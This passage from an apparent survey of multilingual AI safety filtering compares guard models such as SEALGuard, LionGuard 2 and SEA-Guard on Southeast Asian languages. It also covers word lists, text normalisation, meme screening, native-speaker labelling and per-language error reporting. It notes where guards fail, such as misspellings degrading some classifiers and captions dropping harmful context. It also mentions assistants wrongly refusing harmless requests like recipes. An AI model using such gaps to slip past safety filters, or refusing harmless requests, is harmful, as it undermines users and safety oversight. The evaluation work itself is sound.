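*SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a third guard model, which covers English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia. The table compares it with LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model, and PolyGuard, the multilingual one trained largely on translations.

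| Guard | Data | Main result | Best rival in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 26,207 texts, mostly Singaporean forum comments | F1 of 88.1% on Singlish | Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, 69.6% |
| CultureGuard | 386,661 examples in nine languages, adapted and translated by software | Average F1 of 84.2% | PolyGuard, 83.1% |
| SEALGuard | 14,800 training prompts, translated from English by Google | F1 of 98% | LlamaGuard, 64% |

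SEALGuard's 98% is the least informative of these scores. Its training and test prompts came from the same English collections. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from one collection and most of the harmful ones came from another, so a classifier could partly succeed by recognising the source. LlamaGuard caught only 59% of the harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages, so language was not its main problem in this test. SEALGuard caught 97% of all harmful prompts, but much of its lead over LlamaGuard probably came from training on similar examples.

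LionGuard 2 is better evidence for training on local data. Tan and colleagues trained versions of it on different sources and compared their average F1 scores. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave 80.3%, on public English datasets alone 45.3%, and on both together 81.5%. Three language models labelled the comments, after the team checked which models agreed best with six people.

The guard also takes little computing to maintain. It adds a small classifier to an existing OpenAI model that turns text into numbers, and it trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor. In a pilot test, LlamaGuard took 16 hours to retrain on the same kind of data, using a specialised chip, and then scored four points higher on Singlish. A government office that has to keep up with new slang might reasonably prefer the guard that trains faster. But it shouldn't use LionGuard 2 for Tamil, because Google's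 commercial filter scored higher on the Tamil part of RabakBench (73.4% against 66.6%).

A guard built for one country may not work in a neighbouring one. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write safe and harmful prompts about local subjects in seven Southeast Asian languages. They scored guards by AUPRC, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, across every threshold. LionGuard 2 scored 78.5 out of 100 and LlamaGuard scored 95.7, although LionGuard 2 had scored higher on Singlish.

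One reason is that LionGuard 2 was never meant for five of the seven languages. Another is that the Singapore team counted a text as flagged only if a guard's score passed 0.5, whereas LlamaGuard did best on this benchmark with a threshold near 0.1. A guard that looks weak in Thai may only need a different threshold. Platforms adjust thresholds routinely, and a developer could do the same for each language with a small set of labelled examples.

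Guards had more trouble with local taboos than with language. On average, they scored about six points lower in the local languages than in English. They scored about 36 points lower on prompts that depended on local taboos than on clear-cut prompts, even when both were in English. Part of this larger gap arises because the measure used, AUPRC, tends to be lower when harmful examples are rarer, as they were among the taboo prompts. Telling a model to consider the country's norms helped only if it had learned about the region. The instruction raised the score of a Southeast Asian version of Gemma by 7.3 points in the local languages but slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

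In a follow-up, *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained guards on generated examples about local food, festivals, politics and other subjects. On the taboo prompts in local languages, their largest guard scored 61.7 and the best existing one scored 59.4, a small lead on a benchmark made by the same team. In early experiments, adding general safety data made the guards worse on cultural prompts, so one guard may not be the best choice for both uses.

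Other developers aim to cover more languages. *CREST* (2025) trained a guard model on English examples translated into 13 high-resource languages, with the aim of covering 100. Such a model may recognise a plain request for a weapon in many of those languages, but translated English examples are unlikely to teach it what is taboo in Myanmar.

### Word lists

A word list costs little, and a company can add a new slur to it within minutes. It works best for strings that have almost no innocent use. When Facebook banned *kalar*, it removed posts about chairs and split peas because the string also appeared in ordinary words.

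A list of blocked words also goes out of date. A researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people spreading hatred in Kenya used *madoadoa* ("spots") before they adopted a phrase from a song. A filter that still blocked the old word might stop little except harmless uses, such as questions about leopards.

Blocking requests by word has further problems when an assistant does it. Many harmful requests contain no slur, and a teacher, translator or moderator may need to ask what a slur means. It is better to pass requests that contain a listed word to a guard model, which checks the whole sentence.

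A guard can also learn something like a word list from its training data. For *SEA-Guard*, the researchers generated a million examples per language and found that a simple program could confidently label about 13% of them by counting words. In such data, harmless examples are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a guard can learn to judge by sentence form. The researchers deleted the examples that the program could confidently label, and the guard did about as well without them.

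### Converting text to a standard form

Conversion is most reliable when two sequences of codes stand for the same text. A computer can store *é* as one character or as an *e* followed by a separate accent. Converting both to one form loses no information, takes almost no time and helps a filter treat them alike. Facebook's conversion of Zawgyi Burmese to Unicode was similar but harder, because the software first had to guess which encoding the writer had used.

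Romanised spellings can be ambiguous. In Hindi, a writer may type *kal* for कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow") or for काल (which can mean "time" or "death"). Software has to choose from the context, and a wrong choice could make a harmless post look like a threat or hide a real one.

A good classifier may not need its input text cleaned up first. Tan and colleagues added random misspellings, punctuation and capitals to RabakBench's Singlish texts. The F1 score fell only from 87.1% to 85.6% for LionGuard 2, but from 64.0% to 52.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. Correcting spelling beforehand might help OpenAI's tool, but it would add little to LionGuard 2.

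Developers also convert their training data, which can make it differ from what users type. The instructions for translating the training data of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard for 46 languages, require Hindi in Devanagari and rule out romanised text. This makes the data consistent, but many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters. The developer would have to convert users' requests too, or include romanised examples in training. Neither change would help the guard recognise a correctly spelled insult that depends on local history.

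### Text extraction, captions and image matching

A platform can extract the words from a meme and screen them with its text classifier. The results of *Multi3Hate* suggest that extracting the words can also help a vision-language model with memes in languages other than English, provided the model still receives the picture.

Replacing the picture with a written description is riskier. ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), which does this, helped some models much more than others. A description can also leave out the detail that matters. For the meme about New Year in Cologne, a captioning model might describe the scene and the words accurately but miss the reference to the 2015 assaults, leaving the text filter with nothing to flag.

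Some ability to screen pictures may carry over from text. The team built the *SEA-Guard* models on vision-language models, trained them only on text, and then tested them on English tests that included pictures. They beat comparable general models in six of seven settings, but scores were much lower when a request's safety depended on the picture. On household instructions paired with safe or unsafe scenes, the SEA-Guard models scored between 53 and 62 and the general models about 50, which is what guessing would give if half the pairs were unsafe.

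Image matching transfers least well to AI assistants because it identifies a picture but not what the user wants done with it. A platform can apply one ruling to every copy of a meme. People who send that meme to an assistant may want a translation, an explanation, a joke or a hundred versions to harass someone with.

Matching still makes sense for images that an assistant should never process, such as known child sexual abuse material. For memes, a bank could store a native speaker's explanation of the image instead of a verdict, and the assistant could use that explanation when judging the request. Someone would have to keep checking the entries, because one mistake can affect every copy of an image, as with the Colombian police cartoon.

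### Native speakers as writers, labellers and testers

Hiring native speakers is the best supported of these practices for developers, and it costs them less than it costs platforms. A platform has to pay reviewers for as long as people keep posting, while a developer can pay native speakers to write or correct a set of examples once, then reuse it with each new model and update it as the language changes.

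For *SEA-Guard*, 32 native speakers checked 100 generated examples each, at $18 an hour. They rated 79.5% as good and another 12.3% as awkwardly written but correctly labelled. The remaining 8.2%, which the automatic checks had missed, were poor in both writing and labelling. Most of those were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched into Thai or English. If the sample was typical, about 70,000 of the 870,000 examples per language were faulty. At three minutes per example, the whole check would have cost less than $3,000.

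Native speakers also supply subjects that a translated test would leave out. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, they proposed 1,338 local topics and wrote prompts about them. Four people labelled each of the harder prompts, and they disagreed more about cultural material than about general harms. For example, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not. The team marked prompts without a clear majority as "sensitive". The three guard models whose scores the team examined all tended to rate these prompts as clearly safe or clearly harmful, even though people disagreed about them.

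Finding suitable people can be harder than paying for them. The team could not recruit qualified annotators for Brunei, Cambodia, East Timor or Laos. It also required an English test, which excludes many people who know a language best. Some communities are also unhappy about pay. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that Google had proposed that local experts work as volunteers.

Testing by native speakers can reveal weaknesses that a general benchmark would miss. Native speakers put together 391 test cases for Tan and colleagues. On these cases, LionGuard 2 beat the next-best system by 8.3 points in Malay and 2.4 in Chinese, but its results in Tamil were only moderate.

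Governments can share the work of translating prompts and checking answers. In the joint exercise led by Singapore, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, which anyone can now reuse, and each checked answers in one to three languages. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds on rereading an answer. Because the exercise took place outside the companies that made the models, any repair depends on those companies acting on the results.

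### User reports and error rates by language

An assistant's developer could let users report bad answers in their own language. These reports would probably identify more wrongful refusals, such as a refused recipe, than harmful answers, because someone who gets help with a scam has no reason to complain. On a platform, other people can report a harmful post, but nobody else sees a private conversation with an assistant, so developers would still need to test for harmful answers themselves.

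A reporting channel also needs people who can read the reports and change the system, and Facebook largely lacked such people in its early years in Myanmar. Lien and Vishwanath suggest asking randomly chosen speakers of a language to judge disputed posts. A developer could do something similar with disputed refusals that users agree to share, so that it would not have to rely on whoever complains most.

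Publishing error rates by language takes almost no extra work once the tests exist. It doesn't fix a model, but it lets outsiders find problems that don't show in a summary. Translation came out ahead in 13 of 16 languages, but in four of those 13 it still scored worse than guessing. The total alone looked like strong support for using translation almost everywhere, and readers can see the four bad results only because Bell and colleagues published the score for each language.
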